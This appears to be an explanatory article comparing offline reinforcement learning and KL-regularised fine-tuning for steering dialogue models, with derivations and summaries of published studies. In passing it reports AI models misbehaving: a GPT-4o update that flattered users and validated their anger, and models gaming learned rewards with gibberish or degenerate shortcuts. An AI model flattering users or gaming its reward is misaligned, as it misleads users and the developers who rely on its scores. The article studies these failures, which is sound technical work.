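# Offline reinforcement learning and KL-regularised fine-tuning for steering dialogue models

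## What is being compared?

Offline reinforcement learning and KL-regularised fine-tuning are two ways to change how a dialogue model, a language model that writes replies in conversation, behaves after its main training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a reply or a whole conversation receives a numerical score, or reward, for the behaviour the developers want, and training shifts the model toward what scores well. Offline RL uses only a fixed set of recorded conversations. KL-regularised fine-tuning also trains the model to increase reward, but adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A single method can be both offline and KL-regularised, because the first term describes the data and the second describes the penalty.

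A company that wants to train a more cheerful chatbot needs a way to score cheerfulness. This is an ordinary goal, and ChatGPT already has settings for warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) scored sentiment with a program trained on Twitter posts to predict emojis. The score was a weighted sum over 64 emojis, high for positive text and low for negative text. This is a crude measure of cheerfulness, but both offline reinforcement learning and KL-regularised fine-tuning can use it.

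In offline reinforcement learning, the company scores the replies in its old chat logs and trains the model on the scored replies. The logs might show that congratulations score well, or that they lead to happier users three turns later, but they contain no direct evidence about how a joke would do if nobody tried one.

In KL-regularised fine-tuning, the current model usually writes new replies to a batch of prompts, the same program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The KL penalty counteracts the reward to keep the bot from answering every message with a row of exclamation marks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop, though not the penalty, as part of how the company trains ChatGPT's models.

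### Dialogue as a decision process

Both methods treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choices under uncertainty. The idea is old in dialogue research. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites work from 2007 and credits offline RL for language models with reviving the idea. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the model's next output. The user then replies, and the conversation including that reply becomes the next state. The reply may also supply the reward.

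A policy π is the rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A language model already is a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a discount between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Jaques and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so a reward two steps ahead counted for a quarter of its face value.

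Researchers differ over what counts as one action. Jaques and colleagues used single tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used whole replies. Their model questions patients about symptoms, and each action pairs a question with a decision to continue or stop. With tokens, a model can score every possible action, but a cheerful sentence takes a dozen actions and the reward arrives only after the last. Whole replies mean fewer actions before the reward, but there are too many possible replies to list, so training relies on a few sampled candidates. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, chose tokens partly to avoid the extra computation of that sampling.

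The comparison also depends on whether the reward measures positive sentiment in the bot's reply or in the user's answer. Jaques and colleagues used a separate reward for each. A program can score any reply the model generates, but scoring the user's answer requires a user to have answered. Logs contain real answers only to the replies that users received. Online training generates new replies, so to reward positive answers it needs live people, a simulated user, or a model that predicts the user's reaction.

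### Distance from the base model

The base model is the model before steering. Papers also call it the reference model or the prior. Write π₀ for its policy and π for the steered one. For a conversation x, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

with the sum running over every possible reply y. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and positive otherwise.

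Suppose only two replies were possible, a cheerful one and a flat one. The base model gives the cheerful reply a probability of 0.2, and steering raises that to 0.6. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38 nats. If the base model had given the cheerful reply a probability of only 0.001, raising it to 0.6 would produce a divergence of about 3.5 nats, because the divergence grows when steering favours a reply the base model would almost never have given. The divergence doesn't show which behaviour changed, so a model that has become gloomy can have the same divergence from its base as one that has become cheerful.

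There are far too many possible replies to sum over. The usual shortcut, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to sample replies from the model being trained, compute the log-probability that each of the two models assigns to them, and average the difference.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the models. Swapping the two models in the first example gives about 0.33 nats instead of 0.38. This asymmetry is why KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". The version above, with the steered model first, is the reverse KL, the most common penalty in training from human feedback. It penalises the steered model for giving high probability to text that is improbable under the base model. Forward KL puts the base model first and penalises the steered model for giving low probability to text that is likely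 under the base model.

The available data can affect which KL direction is practical. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that estimating forward KL requires samples from the reference model, which a fixed dataset can supply if that model generated it. Reverse KL averages over samples from the model being trained. Jaques and colleagues still used reverse KL offline, by including a per-token penalty in the reward.

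### Where the text comes from, and what holds the model back

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes online from offline learning by how the training data is collected. An online learner updates on data that its latest policy has just gathered. An offline learner trains on a fixed dataset that another policy, possibly an unknown one, produced beforehand, and the new policy interacts with the environment only after training ends. Many off-policy methods fall in between because they reuse old data but keep collecting more.

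For language models, the difference between offline and online training has become a matter of degree. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many training updates passed before the copy of the model that writes replies received the latest weights. They tested a fully online setting, which refreshed the copy after every update, an offline setting, which never refreshed it, and intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. Even the offline runs used replies that the starting model had written for the experiment, rather than replies from existing chat histories.

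"Offline" training can use quite different kinds of text. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) applies the term to training on pairs of replies from simulated conversations. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model instead learns from real users' responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, taken from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT users' chats.

A method can use new replies without collecting new conversations. Wei and colleagues call their method offline, and its conversation histories came from a log. But the model wrote new candidate replies to those histories and a grader scored them, so this part of the method is online. Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs for general instructions also started from recorded WildChat prompts.

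Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, explain why this matters over several turns. In use, a chatbot faces histories that its own earlier replies helped to create. If the newly cheerful bot chirps at a grieving user, the angry answer may resemble nothing in the log. They prove that the difference in total reward between the trained policy and the one behind the log is at most

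$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and ε_i is how far the two policies differ at turn i. With the same ε at every turn, the sum is 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten. This is a ceiling on the difference, not a forecast of damage, and it limits improvement just as it limits loss.

The other choice is how to keep the model near its base. A KL penalty does this explicitly. Some methods instead stay within the data by using value estimates only for choices that appear in the log. Filtering trains the model to imitate only the best-scoring replies. This keeps the model close to those replies, and close to the base model only as far as the replies resemble the base model's own output.

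Developers can also use no restraint. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 3,667 recorded message pairs to sound warmer and trained five models to imitate them, without a reward. The models became warmer, but also 7.43 percentage points more likely, on average, to answer factual and medical test questions wrongly. A KL penalty might not have prevented that, since changing very few words can make a correct reply wrong.

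The base model does not have to be the model that generated the logged data. Several recent theoretical analyses assume that it is, but *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows one policy to generate the data and another to serve as the reference. A company could therefore train its new model on last year's model's chats while penalising distance from the new model as it was before this training.

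The table below places five methods on the two axes. Q-learning predicts the total future reward of each possible choice. Snell and colleagues' ILQL (implicit language Q-learning) adapts it to language models. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still treats ILQL as popular. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the algorithm behind the first wave of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In RLHF, a model trained on people's preferences usually scores the replies.

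| Method | Where the training text comes from | What holds the model near its base |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with KL-control | Recorded conversations | KL penalty toward a pretrained model |
| ILQL | Recorded text with rewards | Staying within the data; the learned values adjust a model that imitates the log |
| Filtered fine-tuning | The best-scoring part of a log | Filtering; no KL penalty |
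| DPO | Pairs of replies prepared in advance; fresh pairs in online variants | A KL penalty built into the loss, effective only on the kind of replies in the data |
| PPO-based RLHF | Fresh replies, often to recorded prompts | Usually a KL penalty |

DPO fits its cell least well. It is derived from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that the two are equivalent only under an unrealistically strong assumption. Offline DPO evaluates the model's probabilities only on replies like those in its dataset, so if the reference model covers the space of possible replies poorly, the true reverse KL has no upper bound.

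### Two meanings of "regularisation"

Jaques and colleagues concluded that their offline method was a better option than "regularization" for training a specific behaviour into a bot. The winning model also had a KL penalty, so this result cannot show that offline RL is better than KL penalties.

The "regularization" that lost the comparison came from Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*. They attached a small extra network to the component of their dialogue models that tracked the conversation from turn to turn. This network predicted each utterance's emotional content, as judged by the emoji program, and a numerical summary of its meaning. Errors in those predictions added to the training loss, which pushed the component to encode sentiment and meaning. Feature regularisation is a good name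 for this method, which involves no base model and no measure of distance from one. It also doesn't favour cheerfulness, since a network can detect that a sentence is happy without being more likely to write one.

Some of these models also contain another kind of KL term, which compares two distributions over a hidden variable inside the network. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list it among their automatic metrics, but it does not measure how far steering has moved a model's replies.

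### Why train offline?

The most obvious reason to train on logged conversations is cost. Levine and colleagues point out that a dialogue system has to succeed with real people, and that practice conversations with live humans may be prohibitively expensive at the scale training needs. Businesses whose staff already chat with customers can record those conversations instead. A log can also be reused with new rewards, so a company that decides this year that it wants a cheerful bot can score last year's chats for cheerfulness. Jaques and colleagues worked out several rewards after their conversations had ended and trained a separate bot on each.

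The other reason is safety. Jaques and colleagues wanted to test a policy before deploying it, and cited the chatbot that Microsoft deleted in 2016 after it turned offensive within 24 hours. This is a strong argument against letting a bot learn live from the public, but a much weaker one against online training in general. A model trained online can write new replies for an automatic scorer without any user seeing them, and developers can test it before release as they would a model trained offline.

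Such checks can fail in either case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained with rewards that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. Pre-release evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

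## How does KL-regularised fine-tuning change behaviour?

KL-regularised fine-tuning makes high-scoring replies more likely, starting from the probabilities the base model gave them. A modest gain in reward can make a cheerful reply common if the base model often wrote it, but one it almost never wrote needs a much larger gain.

### The objective and its optimum

For a conversation x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

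$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for reply y. The KL coefficient β sets the price of distance. At β = 0.1, a model that moves 10 nats from its base has to earn at least one extra point of reward to make the move worthwhile.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. The KL term is the average of ln(π/π₀) over replies from π. Dividing the whole objective by −β therefore turns it into a quantity to minimise:

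$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Now define a new distribution, in which Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting π* into the expression above turns it into D_KL(π‖π*) − ln Z(x). Z doesn't depend on π, so the expression is smallest when the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the base probability times exp(reward/β), renormalised.

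Suppose the base model has three possible replies to a user's good news: flat, friendly and exuberant. At β = 1, their rewards give multipliers of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities.

| | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reply | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
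| Friendly reply | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Exuberant reply | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Mean reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

The first 0.30 nats add 0.56 points of reward, and the next 0.76 nats add only about another 0.5. Always giving the exuberant reply would earn the full 2 points but put the model 2.30 nats from its base. At β = 1, its net score would be −0.30, lower than both the untrained model's 0.50 and the optimum of 0.77.

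Only differences in reward matter, so adding a point to every reply's reward changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so values of β are hard to compare across experiments unless the rewards have the same scale. Replies with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the base model.

If the base model gives a reply zero probability, KL-regularised fine-tuning leaves it at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole reply can still be extremely small. At β = 1, a one-in-a-million reply needs a reward 13.8 points higher than that of the base model's near-certain favourite to become equally likely, compared with 1.4 points higher at β = 0.1.

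### The training loop

Nobody can list every possible reply and reweight it, so training moves toward the optimum by sampling. One round of online training goes like this:

1. The current model writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. A scorer, such as a sentiment program or a reward model trained on people's preferences, gives each finished reply a number.
3. The current model and a frozen copy of the base model each compute the probability of every token in the reply. The training code subtracts β times the log-ratio, ln(π/π₀), from the reward at each token.
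4. The algorithm estimates each token's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the average choice at that point.
5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

In step 3, suppose the base model gave the word "wonderful" a probability of 0.02 and the current model gives it 0.2. The log-ratio is 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points. If the current model gives a word a lower probability than the base model did, the word gets a small bonus instead. The scorer usually gives its score only at the end of the reply, while the penalty applies to every token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), if later rewards are not discounted, the token penalties add up on average to the KL divergence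 for the whole reply.

PPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the reply, and let Â be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, for instance, PPO gives no further credit for raising a good token's probability once it has risen by 20%. This limit is measured against an older version of the model that moves forward as training proceeds, whereas the KL penalty is measured against a reference model that usually stays frozen, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains. A model can therefore take many small steps that PPO allows and still end up far from its base.

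PPO trains an extra value network to estimate the advantage in step 4. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keep most of this loop but estimate the advantage with less computation, by comparing several replies to the same prompt. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO and RLOO on conversations where the goal was a helpful answer. GPT-4 Turbo, used as the judge, chose RLOO's replies over the reference replies 88% of the time and PPO's 73% of the time. RLOO's replies were also about twice as long, so length may explain part of the gap.

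The effect of the KL penalty depends on where it is placed and how the divergence is estimated. PPO-based RLHF subtracts the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, used the plain log-ratio as its estimate, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), while DeepSeekMath used a different one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that putting the plain log-ratio in the loss adds noise but does not pull the model toward its base, because the log-ratio's gradient averages to zero.

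GRPO's estimate pulls the model back towards the reference model and measures the divergence correctly on average. But its gradient isn't the gradient of the whole-reply KL divergence, so training optimises something other than the stated objective. Shah and colleagues tested this on maths problems and found that training with GRPO's estimate was stable but led to lower scores than subtracting the log-ratio from the reward. Two papers that both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" may therefore have trained their models in quite different ways.

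### From melodies to happier stories

The objective was applied to sequence generation before large language models existed. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to compose melodies, which tended to repeat notes. The team froze one copy as the prior and trained another to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the prior. The share of notes in excessively repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. When the team trained on the rules alone, the network chose notes to which the original gave little more probability than a random choice would.

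A second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* rewarded a network for generating valid, drug-like molecules. The network could exploit this reward by repeating a single nitrogen atom or writing long chains of carbon, so the team added penalties for such output. The tuned network still produced simpler molecules with more carbon than the original did, partly because the original already gave carbon a high probability. A KL penalty gives little protection against a shortcut to which the base model already gives a high probability, which for a cheerful chatbot probably includes using exclamation marks.

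In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied KL-regularised fine-tuning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They first trained it further on books, then gave it short excerpts from stories to continue. People saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices, then used PPO to train the language model on 2 million sampled continuations.

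Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the model was beyond the target and lowering it when the model was closer. The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for a second task that rewarded vivid physical description. The continuations were at most 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is roughly 0.4 nats per token. At that distance, a typical happy continuation was about 22,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the base model.

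On 1,024 new excerpts, a majority of three raters preferred the steered model to the base model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a police constable at a counter. The base model's continuations opened with routine introductions and questions, while the steered model's had the constable smiling, with his eyes twinkling in one version. Training on 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 brought no clear improvement. A model steered by a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews did much worse, losing to the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases.

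Ziegler and colleagues call their main sentiment model "offline" because people rated only the base model's continuations, before RL began. The language model still generated and learned from new text throughout training, so these results are not evidence about offline RL. Collecting new ratings during training made no difference to sentiment; raters split 50–50 between the two versions.

Without a KL penalty, the model trained on the review classifier's score responded to every excerpt in the published samples with the same gibberish, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated it 99.97% positive. In the main experiment, the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people judged only its style.

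The KL penalty keeps a model's text natural but controls little else, as one bug showed. A code change accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training optimised for negative sentiment while still keeping the text close to natural language. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, in fluent prose. The team was asleep and found out after training had finished.

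### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty is not only a practical fix but also makes fine-tuning a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises. The formula for π* does the same, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the example above, the base model gives the exuberant reply a 10% probability, and the evidence at β = 1 raises it to 34%.

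The derivation also showed that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence between the model and π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, which approximates a posterior distribution with the closest one that a given model can represent. Korbak and colleagues say this separates two kinds of failure: developers can define the wrong target or fail to reach the right one. Both occurred in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, where the gibberish came from a bad target. In another test, with a known sentiment reward, they estimated the optimal policy and found that PPO was still well short of it after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

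Without the KL penalty, if one reply scores higher than all the others, the optimal policy gives that reply every time, because moving any probability to it from the others raises the mean reward. This would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

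Korbak and colleagues concede that for tasks such as translation there is a case for caring only about the single best output, though they add that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. A chatbot, by contrast, would soon become tiresome if it greeted everyone with the same sentence. But developers who want variety could reward it directly, so the Bayesian argument gives a coherent reason for the KL penalty without showing that it is the only good solution.

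*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into a bonus for spreading probability over many replies and a bonus for text that the base model finds likely. The first bonus isn't enough on its own. When Ziegler and colleagues used it without the second, the model still produced gibberish.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the penalised optimum gives every reply a non-zero probability, as long as the base model does, but its conclusion that the model cannot collapse is true only in the narrow sense that no reply's probability reaches zero. With β = 0.1 in the three-reply example, the exuberant reply has a probability above 99.9% and the flat reply about one in 80 million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak penalty or equal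 rewards for correct answers tend to produce a target distribution that is itself concentrated. Equal rewards preserve the base model's odds, so a phrase that it strongly favours stays much more likely than equally cheerful alternatives.

The Bayesian result describes the end point of training, and developers often stop before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping at a chosen KL distance also keeps a model near its base, although the formal result probably doesn't hold in that case. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is also little help in choosing β.

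### When the user replies

The Bayesian interpretation becomes weaker over several turns because the model does not control the user's answers. Within a single reply, each token the model chooses determines the next state, as each note does in *Sequence Tutor*.

Suppose that β = 1 and the reward comes from the user's reaction. Congratulations always earn 1 point, while a joke earns 2 points from half of users and 0 from the rest. Both average 1 point, so the KL-regularised optimum multiplies their base probabilities by the same factor, e (about 2.7). Applying Bayes' rule to whole conversations would instead weight the joke by the average of e² and 1, which is about 4.2, and so favour it over congratulations. That calculation treats the user's laughter, as well as the joke, as something training can make more likely.

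The correct formula for several turns replaces the immediate reward with a Q-value, Q-learning's prediction of total future reward. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, with β for their penalty weight,

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},$$

where V(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here Q averages over the answers that a user might give, and it counts the KL penalties still to come as costs. The usual RLHF set-up avoids the problem by treating the conversation so far as a fixed prompt and scoring one reply. Brown and colleagues did this in their own dialogue test, where the model wrote only the last reply. A cheerful bot trained this way learns only which reply scores well now.

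### Is the penalty still in use?

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, usually measured from the instruction-tuned model and sometimes from an earlier RL checkpoint. His account is a practitioner's overview rather than a survey of companies' recipes.

There is more reason to loosen the KL penalty when training on checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers. Shah and colleagues trained two models on maths problems with β between 0.05 and 1, and in the stable set-ups smaller values gave higher scores. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of maths training but substantially lowered accuracy. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL that training penalised, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. The models stayed close to the base model on the answers they gave, but had dropped other lines of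 reasoning it could produce.

Results differ partly because studies use different base models. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that when the base model is already capable, a KL penalty preserves useful diversity but reduces training accuracy somewhat, and that the penalty hinders training when the base model is weak. Online RL may also need a weaker penalty than the theory suggests. Lambert describes 2026 work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the many good solutions to a new task, online RL tends to reach ones close to the base model even without a penalty.

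That tendency didn't stop the model from writing gibberish, probably because of its reward. Nonsense rarely contains the right answer to a maths problem, but it can easily fool a sentiment classifier. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), a more recent example with a learned scorer, a model had to describe things so that a listener model could identify them. Without a KL penalty, it earned more reward late in training, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and did worse in the overall evaluation. Rewarding cheerfulness is much more like this case than like maths, so success with a weak penalty on maths is a poor reason to drop the penalty when training a cheerful chatbot.

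The age of the training text matters too. Shah and colleagues also tried asynchronous training, in which the replies come from versions of the model that are several updates old, though still far more recent than a company's old chat logs. Some of these runs became unstable without a KL penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilised them with either the log-ratio in the reward or GRPO's version of the penalty.

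Developers can also loosen the penalty by updating the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodic resets, which make the current model the new reference. If every stage reached its optimum, two stages at the same β would multiply the base probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, which is the same as halving β from the start. In practice, the resets worked better than either a fixed β or one that shrank on the matching schedule. The paper attributes this to each reset holding the model near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. After a few resets, though, the model can be far from the original even when the KL penalty is small.

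## How does offline RL learn from conversations the model did not conduct?

Offline RL uses logged conversations to estimate how much reward each possible reply would eventually bring, then makes the replies with high estimates more likely. A log contains little evidence about replies that nobody sent, so methods differ mainly in how they keep bad estimates for those replies from influencing the model.

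### Q-learning from a log

In Q-learning, a network learns to predict future reward from one logged step at a time. A step consists of the conversation so far (s), the token that came next (a), the reward (r) and the conversation after that token (s′). Training moves the network's estimate for the logged token toward a target:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next token, as the network currently estimates it. This method, called bootstrapping, carries reward backwards through a conversation. If a user writes "you've made my day", the reward first raises the value of the last token in the bot's message, then the token before it, and eventually the opening words of the conversation.

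The update works the same way whoever chose the logged token, so in principle a model can learn from any log. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), an early version of their 2020 study, used chats with more than 40 different dialogue models. Partway through a bot's message, the next state s′ is the same text plus one token. After the last token, the training code appends the user's logged answer, and the target uses the estimated value of the first token in the bot's next message. The user's reaction therefore affects the value of everything the bot said before it.

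### Why the maximum fails

The problem comes from taking the maximum over possible next tokens. At most points in a free-form conversation, the log contains only one next token, because nobody else had exactly the same conversation. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, the network has to estimate the values of the other 19,999 from similar situations, and the maximum selects the highest estimate.

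Suppose 20,000 tokens are all worth zero, and each token's estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the largest is about 4. Q-learning would therefore use about 4 as the value of the next step, when the correct value is zero. With only ten tokens, the largest estimate would be about 1.5.

Bootstrapping then carries the mistake into earlier estimates. If 20 successive steps each added an error of this kind, the first estimate would be almost 4 points too high with the discount of 0.5 that Jaques and colleagues used, and about 72 points too high with the 0.99 that Snell and colleagues used. Real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, but they can accumulate more when the discount is higher.

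Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning wrong value estimates for choices that the log rarely or never contains. They trace it to several related causes. The log may contain nothing similar to the choice. It may also contain too few outcomes, so that the estimate of how users react to a joke depends on one user's laugh. Training also gives the most weight to what is common in the log, so the estimates can be poor for the choices a new policy prefers.

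Online training tends to correct overestimates. If a model overestimates how well a joke will go over, it tells the joke, gets a poor response and lowers its estimate. A model that learns from a fixed log can't try the joke on a user, so it never gets the response that would correct its estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot. One agent acted and learned as usual, while a second learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, an offline agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon chose actions that it wrongly valued above the expert's, and it failed to learn the task.

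More logged data doesn't necessarily help. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a simulated robot's performance improved during offline training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets generally didn't prevent the fall, so it was not ordinary overfitting. The targets became less accurate as training continued.

Jaques and colleagues published sample chats with a bot they had trained with plain Q-learning. It asked one user "where did you say to me?", a phrase that did not come from the log. The reward favoured questions, which can explain why the bot asked only questions and made every message as long as it could, but extrapolation error is a better explanation for the broken English.

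Wei and colleagues gave extrapolation error as a reason to avoid Q-learning in dialogue. The other methods in this section still use value estimates but try to limit the effect of this error.

### Choosing only among plausible tokens

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which takes the maximum only over actions similar to those in the log. One network learns to imitate the logged actions and generates several candidates. Another adjusts them slightly, and the Q-network picks the candidate with the highest value. The researchers proved that the basic version does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, starting from any logged state, if the number of states is finite and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. This guarantee doesn't cover conversations, because the same message can get different replies.

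Their method was for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. Jaques and colleagues adapted it to tokens and used a pretrained language model to propose the candidates, since their log was too small to train a good one. The resulting rule is

$$a=\arg\max_{a_i\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)}Q(s,a_i),$$

where π₀ is the base model. If the base model proposes ten tokens, the maximum runs over ten estimates instead of 20,000. In the example with unit-variance errors, that alone cuts the overestimate from about 4 to 1.5 or less. The candidates are also ordinary words for that context, so their estimates are more likely to rest on real data.

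Sampling candidate tokens from the base model and choosing the one the network values most has two weaknesses. First, the base model can propose a natural reply that is absent from the log. Second, once a token is among the candidates, its probability no longer affects the choice. A token with a probability of 1% appears in about one in ten sets of ten draws, and if the network overvalues it, the bot will say it every time it appears.

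*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* gives some evidence for the general approach.

That 2019 paper tested another discrete version on Atari games, with each log coming from a single policy. This version did better than all the earlier offline methods in the comparison, several of which did worse than the policy that produced the log.

### Way Off-Policy learning

Way Off-Policy learning, the main method of Jaques and colleagues, makes the base model's probabilities part of the reward. At each token, the model in training receives

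$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c}+\ln\pi_0(a\mid s)-\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

The last two terms are the per-token KL penalty, and c acts as the KL coefficient.

The ln π₀ term counters overestimates by penalising tokens that are unlikely under the base model. A token with a base probability of 0.2 gets −1.6, while a one-in-a-million token gets −13.8, so overestimating the rarer token by 4 points can't close the 12.2-point gap. The −ln π term is an entropy bonus that helps keep the model from collapsing into a few dull replies.

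The most successful version also replaces the hard maximum with a soft one. Jaques and colleagues call it Ψ-learning, after the function that takes the place of Q:

$$\Psi(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{c}+\ln\pi_0(a\mid s)+\gamma\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\Psi(s',a')}.$$

The model then chooses each token with probability proportional to e^Ψ. To see why the soft maximum helps, write Ψ as ln π₀ plus everything else, G. The sum becomes

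$$\ln\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')},$$

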